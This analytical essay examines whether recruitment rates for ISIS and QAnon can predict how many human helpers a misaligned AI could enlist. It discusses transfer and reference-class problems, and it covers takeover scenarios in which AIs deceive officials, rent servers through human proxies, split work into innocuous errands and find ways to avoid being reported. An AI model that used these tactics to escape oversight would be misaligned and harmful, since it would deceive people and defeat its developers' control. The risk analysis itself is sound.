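# Do extremist recruitment rates predict how many people an AI could recruit?

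## What extremist recruitment rates measure, and why they are applied to AI

Extremist organisations reach very large audiences with propaganda, but hardly anyone who sees it joins. The question is whether that record predicts how many people an AI system could enlist if it tried to recruit helpers against its developers' wishes. The answer depends largely on whom the extremist rates count as recruits and what population they divide that number by.

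A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group, such as recruits per person exposed to propaganda. *Yield* is the number of recruits divided by the number of people the recruiter reached. Both figures are hard to interpret unless the denominator is specified. A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An *operative* is any person who carries out a task for a recruiter, knowingly or not. Some operatives are *committed recruits*, who adopt the recruiter's cause and accept lasting sacrifice or danger for it, such as a person who leaves home to fight in a foreign war. A *limited-task helper* does one bounded task, usually for pay or as a favour, and does not adopt the cause. An *unwitting helper* is a limited-task helper who does not know what the task is for or who is behind it, such as a courier who does not know what is in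 a parcel. The extremist figures below count people who travelled, broke the law or carried out attacks for a movement, so they mostly measure committed recruits.

Writers on AI risk care about recruitment rates because, in some of their scenarios, an AI's success depends on how many people it wins over. The online essay *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a misaligned AI that builds a broad base of human support, captures institutions and shifts cultural values over time, rather than trying to take physical power directly. Another, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, responds to the objection that an AI would struggle to find human proxies. It concedes that converts are hard to win because adults already hold competing beliefs, and that religions have grown mostly by other means, such as high birth rates and conquest. But it argues that an AI has advantages over a human cult leader: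 "a god that actually responds to prayers is a far, far easier sell." This is a conjecture, but it can at least be checked against extremist movements, because police, courts and researchers have tried to count their recruits.

### From exposure to action

A person joining a movement can pass through exposure to its message, sympathy with it, contact with a recruiter, commitment, and finally action. People drop out at every step. J.M. Berger, an extremism researcher writing for the Combating Terrorism Center (2015), followed the later steps in the online recruitment of Americans and Europeans by ISIS, the jihadist organisation that seized territory in Iraq and Syria. ISIS supporters searched radical and mainstream Muslim networks for receptive people, and also answered anyone who approached them. They drew the person into a small circle of online friends, moved the conversation to private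 messaging, and then encouraged whichever action the person seemed most likely to take, whether spreading propaganda, emigrating to ISIS territory or attacking at home. Supporters also tried to reach a wider audience by pushing their material into hashtags about the unrest in Ferguson and Baltimore, but Berger saw little evidence that this worked.

The stages are useful for counting, but people do not always go through them in order. *Understanding Political Radicalization*, by the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), reviews several models that treat the stages as a fixed sequence, including a "staircase" from a sense of injustice to joining a terrorist group and a four-stage scheme by analysts at the New York Police Department. It contrasts these models with the work of Marc Sageman, who documented people who joined a militant group through relatives or friends and adopted its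 ideology afterwards. These people are counted as recruits but were never counted as sympathisers, so dividing recruits by sympathisers overstates the share of sympathisers who convert.

### Sixty arrests, several denominators

Berger reported in 2015 that police in the United States had arrested at least 60 people so far that year for criminal acts in support of ISIS.

The United States had roughly 250 million adults, but only a fraction of them were plausible targets. The usual narrower denominator is the 2.15 million adult Muslims whom the Pew Research Center later estimated to live there. Moskalenko and McCauley (2021), in *QAnon*, narrow it further, citing polls in which about 3% of US Muslims agreed that jihad is a personal moral obligation. They put this group at about 75,000 people, although 3% of 2.15 million is 64,500. Berger also gives a denominator based on Twitter accounts, of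 which a minimum of about 40,000 actively supported ISIS and perhaps 2,000 of those tweeted mainly in English.

| Group under the line | Approximate size | The 60 arrests as a rate |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 250 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Adult US Muslims | 2.15 million | 1 in 36,000 |
| Adult US Muslims who regard jihad as a personal duty | 64,500 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Pro-ISIS accounts tweeting mainly in English | 2,000 | 1 in 33 |
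| Americans whom a recruiter contacted | unknown | unknown |

The same 60 people give a rate of one in four million or one in 33, depending on the denominator. All the rows are imprecise. Many of the English-language accounts belonged to people in Britain or elsewhere, a person can run several accounts or none, and arrests miss some recruits. The last row also lacks the most useful figure, the number of Americans the recruiters talked to privately. That figure would help most because an AI that talks to people individually is much more like a recruiter in private conversation than a video on a public feed. Berger says that at least dozens of ISIS supporters were targeting Americans, but he does not count the Americans they approached. If the recruiters talked privately with 600 people, the rate would be one in ten, and if they talked with 6,000, it would be one in a hundred.

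Worldwide totals can produce a stranger rate. *From Daesh to 'Diaspora'*, a report from the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London, counts 41,490 foreigners from 80 countries who became affiliated with ISIS in Iraq and Syria. *The ISIS Twitter Census* (Berger and Morgan, 2015) estimates that ISIS supporters used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts in the autumn of 2014. Together, these figures give about nine affiliates for every ten accounts, as though nearly every online supporter had travelled to join ISIS.

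The two counts describe different populations. Berger and Morgan estimated how many accounts belonged to open supporters. They gathered full data on nearly 50,000 accounts, coded samples by hand, and concluded on conservative criteria that at least 30,000 of these were supporters. Partial data on 1.9 million more accounts added a minimum of 16,000. They excluded bots but kept multiple accounts run by one person. They were much less sure of the upper limit, which is about 70,000 in their summary and 90,000 in the body of the paper. Some of the account holders could not have travelled to ISIS territory because they already lived there. Of the accounts that disclosed a location, 28% were in Iraq or Syria. According to a follow-up article for the Combating Terrorism Center, the 41,490 covers people who travelled to ISIS territory and people born inside it, who were not recruits. Minors made up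 4,640 of the total. The total is probably also too low, because only 26 states had published reliable figures on both women and minors, according to the same article.

Exposure can be estimated crudely from follower counts. The accounts in Berger and Morgan's main sample had an average of 1,004 followers. If that average held for all 46,000 supporter accounts, there were about 46 million links between supporters' accounts and followers, or about 1,100 for each foreign affiliate. The number of separate people reached is unknown, because supporters followed one another, journalists and intelligence officers also followed them, and retweets reached people who followed none of them.

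### Opinion and action

Most people with radical opinions never take radical action, so even a perfect count of sympathisers would far exceed the number who do. McCauley and Moskalenko's *two-pyramids model* therefore separates opinion from action. The base of the opinion pyramid holds people who are neutral about a cause. Above them are sympathisers, then people who justify violence for the cause, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to take part. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing for the cause, through activists who stay within the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one does not imply a high place in the other.

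McCauley and Moskalenko report that at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain regarded suicide bombing in defence of Islam as often or sometimes justified. That projects to tens of thousands of people, while perhaps hundreds took jihadist action, and they conclude that "ninety-nine percent of those with radical ideas never act." Their later paper makes a narrower comparison between the 64,500 or 75,000 American Muslims who felt a duty of jihad and the fewer than 100 whom a count of cases from 2016 to 2018 associated with terrorism. That is at most about one in 650 over three years.

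The gap between belief and crime is even wider for QAnon, the American conspiracy theory about a satanic cabal of paedophiles. Moskalenko and McCauley cite a poll in which 17% of US adults endorsed its central belief, which they project to 36 million people. By 24 February 2021 only 56 QAnon followers, or about one in 640,000, had committed an ideologically motivated crime, including those who entered the Capitol on 6 January. Prosecutors were still bringing charges over the Capitol riot at that date, so the figure was bound to rise, but even a tenfold increase would leave the rate a hundred times lower than the jihadist one. The same researchers measured both movements in the same way, and the share of stated believers who committed a crime differed by a factor of about a thousand.

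Part of that difference may come from the polls. One survey behind the 3% figure questioned 211 people, so 3% is about six people. The wording of the question also matters. The Week's *Can polls really reveal what British Muslims think about terrorism?* describes a 2016 survey by the polling firm ICM in which 4% of British Muslims expressed some sympathy for suicide bombers and terrorists, compared with 1% of a comparison group made up mostly of Christians and people of no religion. When asked instead whether they could understand how a British Muslim might be attracted to radicalism, 13% of the Muslims and 26% of the comparison group said yes. When percentages this small are used to estimate the pool of possible terrorists, careless answers can make up a good share of it. Policy@Manchester (2014) argues that opinion polls of Muslims cannot be used to estimate numbers of terrorists at all.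 That seems right for a precise yield, but the polls still support the weaker claim that stated sympathy is far more common than action, because the gap is much too big for sampling error to explain.

Whether a recruitment rate applies elsewhere depends partly on why so few sympathisers act. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that analysts focus too much on motive, and that means and opportunity may explain more. They cite Humam al-Balawi, who wrote militant posts online for months and did nothing else until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan; he went on to bomb a CIA base in Afghanistan. If they are right, the rate is low partly because few sympathisers were ever equipped or directed, and a recruiter who could give many of them instructions and resources would see a higher one. This conclusion about recruiters is an inference, and al-Balawi is a single, very unusual case. McCauley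 and Moskalenko also note that many people without radical ideas join in violence out of love, revenge, a search for status or a wish to escape, so potential recruits include people who are not sympathisers.

### What the rates leave out

Recruits to extremist groups select themselves. Berger describes people with fairly new accounts who immediately asked for private contact with ISIS recruiters, who often found them suspicious. He adds that news coverage first aroused people's interest more often than ISIS's own output did. Dividing recruits by people exposed to propaganda therefore attributes every recruit to the propaganda, including those who went looking for it.

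Some experiments try to separate the effect of seeing radical material from self-selection, and *Terrorism and the internet*, by Binder and Kenyon, summarises them. A meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled four experiments in which participants passively viewed media content. It found a small effect on radical attitudes and similar outcomes, with a standardised difference of 0.08, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Across 49 observational studies, people who had seen radical material online without seeking it scored higher on radicalisation, with a correlation of 0.24. That is roughly 0.5 on the experiments' scale, about six times as large. Some of the difference is surely self-selection, since people who already lean towards a movement see more of its material. Some may arise because an hour in a laboratory is very different from a year in a forum. The studies do not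 show how much each explanation contributes.

Exposure is common but poorly measured. Binder and Kenyon cite surveys in which 40% to 50% of younger people occasionally met hateful material online. That puts the denominator of a recruitment rate in the many millions, but the surveys don't show how often people met the material or who produced it. The numerator comes from people who carried out attacks or were caught by the authorities. Among 119 people arrested in Spain for jihadist activity, 35% had radicalized exclusively online. Among 439 jihadist attackers in eight Western countries, 18% had radicalized online, and among 235 extremist prisoners in England and Wales, 12% had done so primarily online. Most of the others had some or all of the decisive contact face to face, so dividing every known recruit by an online audience attributes to the internet much of the influence that friends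 and relatives had.

Another problem is that a list of recruits has no comparison group. If 40% of a movement's recruits attended university, we can't tell whether university makes joining more likely without knowing how many of the people who didn't join also attended. Interviews about recruits' lives have the same weakness. Cerina and colleagues pointed out in a 2022 preprint that the events that seem to have pushed someone into extremism may be just as common among people who never got involved.

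*Explaining Recruitment to Extremism*, the finished paper by Cerina, Barrie and colleagues, uses a *case-control* design from epidemiology, in which researchers studying a rare disease start with patients and add healthy people for comparison. The paper compares 1,051 ISIS recruits from leaked border documents with 5,093 respondents to a general survey, all of them Sunni Muslim men from nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Recruits are vastly over-represented in this combined sample, so the statistical model corrects for this with the term log(n₁ / (π × n₀) + 1), where n₁ is the number of recruits in the sample, n₀ the number of survey respondents and π the share of recruits in the real population. The "+ 1" allows for the chance that a few survey respondents later joined ISIS themselves.

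For Tunisia, with 426 recruits, 589 respondents and a π of 2 per 1,000, the expression inside the logarithm is about 360, meaning that a recruit was about 360 times as likely as a non-recruit to end up in the data. For Egypt, with 66 recruits, 551 respondents and a π of 4 per 100,000, it is about 3,000. The researchers took π from outside their data. If their value were ten times too low, every predicted probability of joining would also be about ten times too low, but comparisons between different types of men would hardly change. In their simulations, they did not test a badly wrong π, and they accept that lists of recruits are probably incomplete. The design is good at showing who was likelier to join, but any estimate of how many joined depends on the same uncertain counts that other researchers use.

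Knowing someone's profile does little to narrow down who will join. The likeliest recruit in the nine-country model is an unmarried 18-year-old man of high status with a university education who is no longer studying. His odds of joining are about 23 times those of the average profile, but his predicted rate is still only about 5 in 10,000. Being a graduate in low-status work was associated with a higher chance of joining in Egypt but not in Tunisia. The overall recruitment rate for the same organisation was fifty times as high in Tunisia as in Egypt. Cerina and colleagues added district-level measures of the labour market, support for Islamist parties and past unrest in the two countries, but very few of these helped to predict who joined.

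## Theory: when a rate measured in one setting predicts another

The gap between Tunisia and Egypt shows that one country's recruitment rate can be a very poor predictor of another's, even when only the country changes. Predicting an AI's recruits from extremist records is a case of *transfer*, which means using a rate measured in one setting to predict the rate in another. Here the recruiter changes too, and perhaps what the recruiter asks for.

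The case for using a rate measured in one setting to predict another rests on the *outside view*, or reference class forecasting, which means predicting from how similar past situations turned out. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, contrasts this with the inside view, which predicts from the details of the problem. For example, a builder who has finished ten kitchens late will probably finish the eleventh late, even if the new schedule looks good.

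The outside view of recruitment starts from how rarely people make serious personal sacrifices for a cause. The jihadist and QAnon rates are far apart, but both are tiny, and some of the reasons they are tiny would apply to any recruiter. People who join can lose their jobs, families and freedom, and relatives often notice and object. An AI may also lack the shared identity and community that extremist movements offer, so one could even treat the extremist rate as an upper limit.

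Extremist recruitment rates may not transfer to an AI because the AI may make a different request. ISIS asked people to emigrate to a war zone, whereas an AI might need someone to rent a server or sign for a parcel. It could pay wages or lie about the purpose of the job. It could also hold far more conversations than any group of human recruiters. If all of this changed at once, the extremist rate would no longer measure how often people agree to what the AI is asking.

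*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from early 2026, adds a difference in the relationship between the persuader and the person being persuaded. It describes an AI adviser whom people trust because its advice has been good, rather than a salesman working on a reluctant customer. In its main example, a politician's AI reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. The chief of staff has noticed the man's absences, and a think tank report and a flood of constituents' emails also support the claim, but much of this evidence comes from the AI. She believes the AI because she once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill and suffered politically. Nobody has converted her to a cause, so the rate at which strangers win converts has little bearing on her decision.

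The example is invented, and the essay deliberately assumes a bad case in which the AIs try to deceive, may collude with one another and face no precautions. Its evidence that officials are adopting AI quickly shows that the opportunity exists, but not how often such a deception would work. The essay also cites a meta-analysis in which AI was about as persuasive as humans. Taken alone, that finding would favour using the human rate for each conversation.

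### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster who takes the outside view must decide which past situations count as similar. Suppose an AI offers a lonely accountant $300 to receive a package. She belongs to the class of people who have seen extremist propaganda and the class of people who have been offered a paid errand by a stranger. She may also belong to the class of people who talk to a chatbot every day. Each class has its own rate of agreement, but these rates are averages over groups, so they don't give her individual probability. Narrowing the class makes its members more like her but leaves fewer past cases, and the narrowest class contains only her.

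Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect not only accounts that define probability as a frequency but also others, including some that treat it as a degree of belief. A forecaster therefore cannot escape the problem by calling the extremist rate a starting opinion and adjusting it by judgment, because the starting number still depends on the choice of class.

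Some forecasters apply a stricter test: if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the forecast is only an analogy, and the good record of reference class forecasting doesn't support it. ISIS and QAnon differ a great deal, but in both cases the messages came from people, and the records count those who committed serious crimes or travelled to a war. An AI that openly asked people to risk prison for its cause would be fairly close to that class. An AI that paid people to run errands would be well outside it, and forecasters could then use extremist records to decide what questions to ask, but not to estimate how many people the AI could recruit.

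The class can also go out of date. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term *temporal validity* for whether a finding still holds at a later time, and argues that fast change in the thing being studied can be a large source of error. The ISIS figures come from a period when supporters ran tens of thousands of Twitter accounts and moved receptive people to private messages. A rate from 2015 could be wrong for the same kind of movement today, even with human recruiters.

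### What has to stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can carry the result of an experiment to a population in which they cannot run one. In their simplest example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment in every age group, and researchers want the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by New York's ages:

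P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the sum runs over all age groups. The expression do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The star marks the new population.

The same rule would work for recruitment if the mix of people were the only thing that changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people in one city are socially isolated, and that a recruiter recruits 2% of the isolated people he approaches and 0.1% of everyone else. His overall rate is 0.29%. In a city where 30% of people are isolated, the same recruiter making the same request would recruit 0.67%, about 2.3 times the rate in the first city.

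Reweighting works only if the researcher weights by something that affects the response. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is correlated with age but does not itself affect the response. If New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting, but if they only learn the language earlier, it needs no adjustment and weighting by skill would introduce an error. Data on language skill alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the researcher needs outside knowledge of why the cities differ. University education may raise the same problem in the ISIS records. Its link with joining differed between Egypt and Tunisia, as one would expect if education reflected different experiences in the two countries.

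Pearl and Bareinboim handle such cases by drawing the causes as a diagram and marking each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. If only age is marked, researchers can reweight the old result by age. If the outcome is marked, similar people may respond differently in the new setting, and reweighting by age cannot correct for that. If every variable is marked, nothing from the old study carries over, so researchers need new data from the new population. The formula also assumes that the treatment x stays the same. An AI that replaces a call to emigrate with a paid errand has changed the treatment, so even perfect knowledge of the population wouldn't justify using the old rate.

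Extremist records also lack a randomised trial like the one in the Los Angeles example, because nobody has assigned people at random to be approached by ISIS. Pearl and Bareinboim show that differences in who tends to seek a treatment do not prevent transfer, but only because randomisation in the original study has removed their influence. The numerator of the ISIS recruitment rate still includes people who went looking for a recruiter.

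In another of their examples, drug researchers sometimes measure cholesterol in place of heart disease, which takes years to develop. Once cholesterol looks like a good predictor, companies find new ways to lower it, and researchers must ask whether the old link to heart disease still holds. Stated sympathy for a cause could mislead in the same way about how many people will act. If an AI persuaded a million people to tell pollsters that they had a duty to act for it, the jihadist figure of one in 650 would imply that about 1,500 would act. But the jihadist sympathisers formed their views over years, through friends, events and their own reading. People recently persuaded by a chatbot might act much less often, or more often if the chatbot gave them instructions and money.

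A prediction about direction is easier to defend than one about size. Most people have refused other recruiters, so it seems safe to infer that most will also refuse a dangerous request from an AI. That record doesn't justify a specific acceptance rate, such as one in 650 or one in 640,000.

### Two limits on recruitment

A low rate can come from a shortage of recruiters or from a shortage of people willing to join. The *receptive pool* is the group of people who would agree if someone approached them in the right way. Real approaches often come at the wrong moment or in the wrong words, so only a share of that pool accepts. A simple model then sets two limits:

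recruits = the smaller of (recruiter hours ÷ hours per recruit) and (receptive pool × share who accept)

Recruitment is *recruiter-limited* when the number on the left is smaller, and *supply-limited* when the number on the right is smaller.

Suppose a group uses 50,000 recruiter hours and gains 500 recruits, or one for every 100 hours. An AI then supplies 100 times as many hours at the same quality. The table shows the result for three sizes of the pool of receptive people, 40% of whom accept. All these numbers are invented.

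| Receptive pool | Most recruits the pool can supply | Recruits with 50,000 hours | Recruits with 5 million hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 500 | 500 | 500 | none |
| 2,000 | 800 | 500 | 800 | 1.6 times |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 500 | 40,000 | 80 times |

Every row fits the observed 500 recruits and any yield calculated from them, so the yield alone cannot show whether an AI with 100 times the hours would add no recruits or 39,500. Recruitment figures from before and after a group doubled its recruiters would help far more, because recruits should roughly double in the last row and rise by no more than 60% in the others.

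The model treats hours per recruit as fixed, but they depend on how hard it is to find receptive people. Suppose a group gains a recruit every 100 hours by approaching people at random in a population of 10 million, and 40% of the receptive people it approaches accept. If 2,000 people are receptive, the group finds one in every 5,000 approaches, so each recruit takes 12,500 approaches, which leaves 29 seconds for each. If 100,000 are receptive, each recruit takes 250 approaches, which leaves 24 minutes for each, long enough for a conversation. A group that gains a recruit every 100 hours from a small pool must therefore have some way of finding the right people. The easiest way is to let them come forward, as some people did with ISIS recruiters. If most receptive people already come forward, additional recruiters will find few others.

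Better persuasion also has a limit. If the share who accept in the 2,000-person pool rose from 40% to 100%, the AI would gain 2,000 recruits, four times the original 500. To recruit more, it would have to enlarge the pool, most obviously by asking for less or offering more.

Recruiter hours might matter very little for a sufficiently advanced AI. One estimate, based on rough assumptions about computing costs around 2036, is that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies for a year each. If 1% of 300 million copies spent the year recruiting, they would have about 26 billion hours, enough for 260 million recruits at 100 hours each. The number of recruits would then depend only on the size of the pool and how willing people in it were to join. This assumes that an hour of an AI's attention would persuade people as well as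 an hour of a human recruiter's, which the estimate does not show and which depends on evidence about personal attention.

### The risk that someone reports the approach

Each person approached might tell the authorities. If each does so with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that nobody has reported it after n contacts is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1%, a value invented for illustration, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 contacts and about 0.005% after 10,000.

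A low yield therefore makes secrecy harder. In the population of 10 million with 2,000 receptive people, the group needed 12,500 random approaches for each recruit, which would lead to 12 or 13 reports at this reporting rate. With 100,000 receptive people, there would be about one report for every four recruits. An AI that identified receptive people from their earlier conversations could avoid most of these approaches, which would save time and reduce the number of reports.

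How much a report harms a recruiter depends on what the recruiter has to hide. ISIS advertised its cause, and the police already knew it was recruiting, so a report might lead to an arrest without revealing much about the organisation. A misaligned AI that its developers believed to be safe would have more to lose, because one credible report could lead them to search its conversations and restrict every copy. The same report would come too late if the AI could no longer be shut down or already had what it needed from its helpers.

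The report also has to reach someone who believes it. A person who receives an odd offer of $50 for an errand may well take it for a scam, and so may the official who receives the complaint. If only one report in 100 leads to an investigation, there is a 90% chance of no investigation after 10,000 contacts. After a million contacts, the expected totals are about 1,000 reports and ten investigations. Reports are also unlikely to stay independent of one another. Once a newspaper describes the offers, people who receive one later will recognise it. A larger share of them will probably report it, and officials will probably pursue a larger share of the reports.

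### Three kinds of operative

The receptive pool, the hours per recruit and the danger of a report all depend on what the AI needs a person to do. The table separates limited-task helpers who know whom they are working for from unwitting ones. The entries are inferences from the definitions, except for the rates in the last row, which are the kinds of records one would look for.

| | Committed recruit | Knowing limited-task helper | Unwitting helper |
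|---|---|---|---|
| What they know | The cause and who leads it | The task, its purpose and who wants it | The task, with a false or missing account of its purpose or of who wants it |
| What they risk | Prison, injury, loss of family and work | Dismissal or prosecution for one act | Little that they can foresee, though the police may still arrest them |
| How long they serve | Months or years | Hours or days, sometimes repeatedly | Minutes or days |
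| How replaceable they are | Hard to replace, since winning another takes long | Fairly easy to replace unless the task needs special access | Very easy to replace for ordinary errands |
| Historical rate that fits | Recruits per person in private contact with an extremist recruiter | Acceptances per offer of a paid, illegal job | Replies per job advertisement, or victims per fraudulent message |

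Extremist recruitment records are evidence only about committed recruits. Estimating how many people an AI could pay or deceive into helping would require records of paid and deceived operatives, who may agree much more often because they give up less.

A committed recruit still has advantages for an AI, because they can improvise, keep a secret and continue when a task becomes more dangerous, whereas a courier may quit. An AI that relied on limited-task helpers would need more people and would have to divide its work into pieces that each look acceptable, but it could still be less likely to be reported. Suppose it needs 50 errands done and one person in ten accepts each offer. That takes about 500 approaches, and if 0.1% of approaches are reported, there is a 61% chance that nobody reports any of them. If finding one committed recruit takes 12,500 random approaches, that chance falls to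 about four in a million. These figures are also invented, but they show how 50 helpers could be easier to recruit than one convert.

### How many helpers a takeover would need

Published takeover arguments differ widely in how many people the AI must recruit, and none considered here gives a firm number. One argument concerns a very large number of AI systems that are no more capable than skilled people. To be safe from shutdown, they need property and servers that they control. Human allies could rent these in their own names, so that the authorities would see an ordinary human business. The AIs might recruit these allies through deception, threats or a promise of good treatment after the takeover. In a variant where humans run few AIs, a single system copies itself onto hacked servers, recruits a few allies and earns money until the allies are renting enough computers for a large AI population.

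A handful of helpers with limited tasks might be enough for this, and some could be unwitting, such as factory workers who build robots that the AIs can secretly control. The AIs might also sign contracts and pay for servers without any ally. A low rate of commitment offers little protection if the AIs need so few people and can look for them anywhere. Even QAnon, with the lowest rate in the extremist record, produced dozens of offenders from its tens of millions of stated believers.

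However, it matters a great deal whether the AI can recruit anyone or needs particular people. A half-joking essay on human traitors supposes that some people would help a rogue AI because they share its aims, and others because they love it as a friend or companion. The essay argues that the second group would be more dangerous, because they would help whatever the AI's aims were, and a safeguard that requires an authorised person's approval fails if that person is one of them. If only 20 people have the authority the AI needs, and one in 1,000 people would help it, the chance that at least one of the 20 would help is about 2%. Among 10 million people with no special authority, the same rate gives 10,000 helpers, none of whom could give the approval it needs. The essay acknowledges that nobody has the data to estimate the real rate. An AI might do better than 2% by spending years in conversation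 with those 20 people, or by helping someone who already trusts it get one of those jobs.

It might also mislead the 20 without winning their loyalty. In the politician's case from *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, she uses her normal powers to act on false advice and never learns that she has helped the AI. The relevant rate there is how often officials check what a trusted adviser tells them. The essay suggests having rival AIs check each other's claims and avoiding a large shared memory across government, so that copies of one AI cannot easily coordinate what they tell different officials. Both measures could reduce the number of people an AI deceives, though they would not reduce the number willing to join its cause.

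The memetic cocoon scenario needs by far the most people, because the AI's movement must be large enough to make shutting the AI down politically unthinkable. The scenario's author expects a plain AI cult to have limited appeal, which agrees with the extremist record. The movement therefore has a devoted core, surrounded by people who like its promise of prosperity and others who think resistance is hopeless and want to be on the winning side. Most of them take part without risk, by buying the movement's products, working in its businesses or voting for its candidates. The recruitment rate of a legal political party or a popular church would predict their number better than the rate at which people left home for ISIS.

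Secrecy also matters less in this scenario, since the AI spreads its message in public and its owner may tolerate the behaviour because it keeps customers engaged. But the scenario needs a long period in which AI can sway populations yet cannot take physical control, and it relies heavily on the most capable systems being confined to a few data centres. Its author rated that last condition at only 2 out of 10. If many groups could run such systems, one of them might try a faster route that needed fewer people.

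## What extremist recruits were offered and what moved them

An AI has no congregation, homeland or paradise of its own to offer, although it could lie about having them. If these were mainly what drew people to ISIS, an AI making the same dangerous request would probably recruit fewer people. But an AI with money could make many of the same offers as ISIS if recruits joined mainly for wages, houses and safety.

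### Which messages raised support

*Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* (Mitts, Phillips and Walter, 2022) measured how ISIS's followers on Twitter reacted to its propaganda in 2015 and 2016. *How ISIS Really Recruits its Members* (Craig, 2019), an article in Columbia University's magazine, says the study covered about 26,000 messages and more than 200,000 followers. *Essays on Extremist Media Strategies and Radicalization* (Phillips, 2022) includes a manuscript version with more detail on the method. The manuscript lists 1,557 archived releases, so the 26,000 figure probably counts each time an account shared one.

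The researchers sorted the appeals into five groups: grievances, ideology, material rewards, military strength and belonging. Software transcribed the speech in the videos and audio files, and Arabic speakers labelled a random sample of 400 transcripts, with three people reading each one. A statistical model trained on those labels then classified the remaining files. For example, a video about public services in ISIS territory counted as material rewards, and one about friendship among fighters counted as belonging. Many files contained several appeals. The researchers also ran image-recognition software on 1,072 videos to find violence. The software detected 1,965 kinds of object, and the researchers marked 76, such as knives, rubble and soldiers, as signs of violence or military activity.

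They measured reactions in a similar way, paying workers to label 30,000 tweets in four languages and training models on those tweets to score more than five million others. They then built a pro-ISIS index by adding together the scores for sympathy with the group, talk about life in its territory, and mentions of foreign fighters.

People who follow ISIS accounts already differ from people who don't, so a simple comparison would have repeated the self-selection problem in the recruitment rates. For each release, the researchers therefore compared followers of the accounts that shared it with other ISIS sympathisers who did not follow those accounts but had expressed similar support in the week before. They then calculated a *difference-in-differences*:

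effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

If the exposed users' pro-ISIS posts rise from 100 to 112 and the unexposed users' rise from 100 to 103, the effect is 12 − 3, or 9 posts. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. This looks reasonable because the two groups' posts had followed parallel trends before it.

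An average release raised pro-ISIS posts by about 2.5% within a day. Messages about grievances, such as Western atrocities against Muslims, raised them by about 11%, those about public services, marriage and family life by about 9%, and those about comradeship by more than 13%. Religious and ideological messages also raised support, as did footage of soldiers and artillery, but brutal violence against people sharply reduced it. Even appeals to comradeship or material rewards reduced support when combined with a lot of violence. But the quarter of users who had been most supportive beforehand posted more in favour of ISIS after violent videos.

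Phillips and his co-authors suggest that ISIS may have used violent videos to pick out its most zealous followers, even though the videos repelled the rest. An AI looking for people to run errands would want as many as possible to accept, so it would have no reason to do this. An AI that wanted a few committed recruits might filter people this way, and would then deliberately recruit only a small share of those it reached.

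The study measured an *attitude effect* (a change in what people say they think), not a *behaviour effect* (a change in what they do), and expressing support for ISIS is very different from joining it. The index also counted mentions of foreign fighters, which people can make without approving of them. The effect was strongest in the first five to ten hours. In the week before the releases, the most supportive tenth of users wrote about 1.9 million pro-ISIS tweets and everyone else wrote about 550,000, so the increases could come largely from enthusiasts posting more. Craig writes that people declared their intention to join after such messages, but the researchers' categories recorded talk about travel to Syria without separating out people who planned to go.

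The effect also depended on how Twitter worked. In February 2016 Twitter began showing users more of the posts their friends had engaged with, and after that the exposed and unexposed groups reacted much more similarly. The researchers think propaganda was reaching the unexposed group through friends. That is plausible, but most of the evidence for an effect still comes from the first 13 months of a two-year study.

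Every user either already followed accounts that spread ISIS propaganda or was otherwise in ISIS's online network, and ISIS made every offer. A free house in the caliphate may appeal only to someone who wants to live there. The study therefore can't show how the same people would react to a house or a wage from a sender whose cause they didn't share.

### What recruits said they wanted

Anne Speckhard, a psychologist who directs the International Center for the Study of Violent Extremism, has interviewed ISIS defectors, returnees and prisoners since 2015. *Talking Back to ISIS*, by Speckhard and Ellenberg, analyses 261 of these interviews. It separates "locals", who lived in places that ISIS took over, from "foreigners", who travelled to join it, tried to, or encouraged others to go. The table shows the three most common motives in each group. Interviewees could give more than one motive,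 and the group sizes are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Most common motives |
|---|---|
| Local men (89) | Employment 40%, basic needs 29%, fighting for Sunni rights 18% |
| Local women (9) | Basic needs 56%, safety 56%, keeping the family together 44% |
| Foreign men (122) | Helping the Syrian people 57%, Islamic identity 41%, building a caliphate 32% |
| Foreign women (41) | Islamic identity 49%, keeping the family together 41%, helping the Syrian people 24% |

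Many local men therefore said that they had joined for a job or to feed themselves. Speckhard and Ellenberg mention people who joined to meet basic needs and never believed in the ideology. These people served longer and at greater risk than limited-task helpers, but like those helpers, they worked for the group without adopting its cause. ISIS personnel files may therefore include people who were not committed recruits.

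The 40% figure is weak evidence of how many people would take a wage from an AI, because it is a share of the men who joined, and nobody knows how many unemployed men in the same towns refused. ISIS also governed those towns. Homeland Security Today's *ISIS in Their Own Words*, a summary of 220 of the interviews, describes locals who felt pressure to join to get food and some safety for their families. An AI could offer a wage, but it couldn't make refusal as dangerous unless it controlled territory.

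Pay mattered much less to foreigners, although promises of free housing, jobs and marriage attracted some. Most described wanting to help fellow Muslims or live as Muslims in a way they felt they could not at home. *In Their Own Words* (Dawson, 2018) similarly argues that many studies of foreign fighters stress poor economic prospects, while interviews suggest that religiosity deserves more attention. This makes sense, because a foreigner who only wanted a job had easier ways to find one than moving to a war zone.

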